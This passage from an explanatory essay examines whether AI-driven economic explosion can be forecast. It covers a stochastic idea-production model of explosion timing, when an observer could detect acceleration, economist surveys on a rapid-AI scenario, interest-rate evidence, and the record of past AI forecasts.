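Growth models mostly describe AI that does human research faster or in larger quantities, which Vinge calls "weak superhumanity". They mostly leave out strong superhumanity, which would be a different kind of mind. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. If strongly superhuman minds greatly changed what an economy produces, output per person might no longer be worth forecasting. This is the best reason to take the event horizon view seriously, but it comes from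 an analogy with animals and has no support from growth theory.

### An explosion with a random date

The idea production function gives one explosion date for each set of inputs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, from October 2026, adds randomness to the function. Ideas arrive one at a time, and each multiplies technology, A, by 1 + h. The wait for the next idea is random, and its average length is proportional to 1/A^(λ−β), so if λ is larger than β, each idea shortens the average wait for the next one.

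Even if the ideas vary in size, an explosion in this model is certain if r is above 1 and impossible if r is 1 or less, so chance affects only the date.

The paper illustrates this with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the central estimates in a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. If every idea doubles A and the first takes 4.5 months on average, each wait is on average 0.76 times as long as the one before, and together the waits add up to 19 months. The table shows the results for ideas of other sizes with the same initial pace of progress.

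| Effect of each idea on A | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Almost zero |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Good and bad luck average out over many small ideas, but with a few enormous ones, the pace of progress depends heavily on when the first one arrives. A tenfold improvement arrives after 15 months on average, but in one case out of twenty it takes more than 45 months.

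These dates are illustrative and depend on an unusually high λ. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as many ideas, but most of the estimates discussed earlier put λ at 1 or less. With λ at 0.6 and the same r of 1.39, the average time to explosion for doubling-sized ideas rises from 19 to 41 months.

The date of the explosion stays just as hard to predict, in relative terms, as it gets closer. If each idea is large enough to cause a doubling, the time left until the explosion always averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to prepare, and wants to be 95% sure of finishing in time, therefore has to start by the time doublings take 5.6 months. If it waits until they take 4.5 months, it is too late to be that sure.

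Not knowing r has a much larger effect. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* also considers a distribution for r with 90% of its probability between 0.73 and 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to explosion is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average is infinite because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long waits. For instance, if λ exceeds β by only 0.01, the explosion takes 54 years. These probabilities are still definite predictions, so the infinite average doesn't make the future unpredictable in principle.

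Forecasts are also uncertain because they depend on practical delays and on what people decide, as well as on what AI can do. If each idea takes a fixed time to start helping research, the model never reaches infinity, much as Ord found for development cycles with a minimum length. With a delay of three months, growth is still faster than exponential, and the logarithm of A doubles about every six months. Companies could also move AI labour from capability research to safety or other work. Moving a constant share would only postpone the explosion, but growth would become exponential if the share rose to 47% by the time A was ten times its present level and to 85% by the time it was a thousand times.

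### How early an observer could tell

The same paper calculates how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. The observer sees every idea arrive and knows both the starting pace and how much each idea would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of ideas, the observer decides which it is, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

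| Effect of each idea on A | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

When ideas are small and frequent, the observer gets more data early and can decide while most of the time remains. When each idea is large enough to produce a doubling, research is already 11 times as fast as it was at the start by the time the answer becomes clear.

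Nobody watching AI companies has such good data. Outsiders see model releases, benchmark scores and papers, not a complete list of ideas. An observer who doesn't know the starting pace probably needs about 1.6 times as many ideas, although the paper does not prove this figure. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas guarantees a low error rate. But real observers can also use evidence that the model leaves out, such as interviews with researchers. The results are a reason not to wait for statistical proof, particularly if progress comes in a few large steps.

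### Growth forecasts for a world with superhuman AI

Some forecasters have already made predictions about what lies beyond Vinge's horizon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked respondents what would happen if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In this "rapid" scenario, AI systems compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. They do this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave the scenario an average probability of 14%.

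If rapid AI-driven change occurred, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year by 2050. The median AI expert expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Over twenty years, 3.5% growth doubles output and 5.3% growth multiplies it by 2.8. The 30% growth that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible would multiply it by 190.

Respondents disagreed more under the rapid scenario than in their ordinary forecasts. The survey found that most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore leave most of that disagreement unresolved.

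The economists' figure of 3.5% looks low for a world with such capable robots. Even Jones and Tonetti, who emphasize weak links, get growth of around 10% or more by 2040 in their fastest scenario. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports one explanation from the researchers, that respondents may have anchored on a familiar number and adjusted too little from it. But respondents also read in the survey that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI, so their figure may partly reflect an expectation of long delays.

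### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might reveal more about their expectations for AI than a survey would. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later, and people who expect extinction have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that the effect should reach even assets with no direct connection to AI, such as US Treasury bonds.

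In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the growth of their consumption and the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1% and consumption growing by 2%, the rate is 3%. The table shows how the yearly rate for a 30-year loan changes if growth might jump to 30% after 20 years.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
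| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of extinction before the loan is due would raise the interest rate about as much as a 10% chance of the jump. We therefore can't infer from interest rates whether investors expect extinction or the jump.

Chow and colleagues observed in 2023 that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Based on the figures in the table, low rates are good evidence that investors were not confident of an explosion within 20 years. They are much weaker evidence that investors thought one very unlikely, because a 10% chance hardly changes the rate.

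Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable, but new goods could make it more valuable. People who expected a treatment in 2045 that added thirty healthy years of life might save more to afford it, which would lower interest rates.

Competition for wealth could push interest rates up instead. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, supposes that AI will transfer workers' income to whoever controls AI systems, and that each household's share of control will depend on its wealth when AI arrives. If that share is proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before AI arrives, compared with about 3% without the competition. Households also accept lower returns from productive capital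 because greater wealth will give them more control over AI. Interest rates and returns on capital therefore diverge, so a forecaster can't use one as a substitute for the other.

If Maresca is right, low interest rates are stronger evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. But the size of the effect depends on an assumed link between wealth and control of AI that nobody has observed. Even if low rates do show what investors expected, the investors could have been wrong.

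### The record of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

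One-year forecasts look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for most benchmarks were fairly close to the actual results, though forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 percentage points.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2025 (median forecaster) | 40% | 40.7% |
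| Score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, at the end of 2025 (median forecaster) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
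| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 (most forecasters) | None | None |

The prediction about mathematics was the furthest off, by almost three decades. The successful prediction in the last row was easier to make, because the economy usually changes little over a year or two.

These errors don't support the strong event horizon claim. Most are in the same direction, and Todd can explain some of them. In early 2025 Todd didn't know whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, so many forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores can rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. After correcting both mistakes, Todd made more accurate forecasts. Finding such mistakes would not help if the future were unpredictable in principle.

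Most of the errors also concern when AI would reach some level of ability, whereas Vinge's argument is about what happens after AI surpasses people. In chess terms, the forecasters misjudged how soon the program would become the stronger player, which is little evidence about whether they could have predicted the winner after that point. For the same reason, accurate forecasts so far are only weak evidence against Vinge.

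The survey's forecasts for the rapid scenario allow a more direct test of the strong event horizon claim, because respondents made them before AI surpassed humans at most work. If AI does so and growth then stays within the range that economists and growth models expected, the claim will have failed for at least one broad quantity. If growth falls far outside that range, the claim will look more plausible, but researchers would still have to rule out an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong value for σ or the speed of automation.
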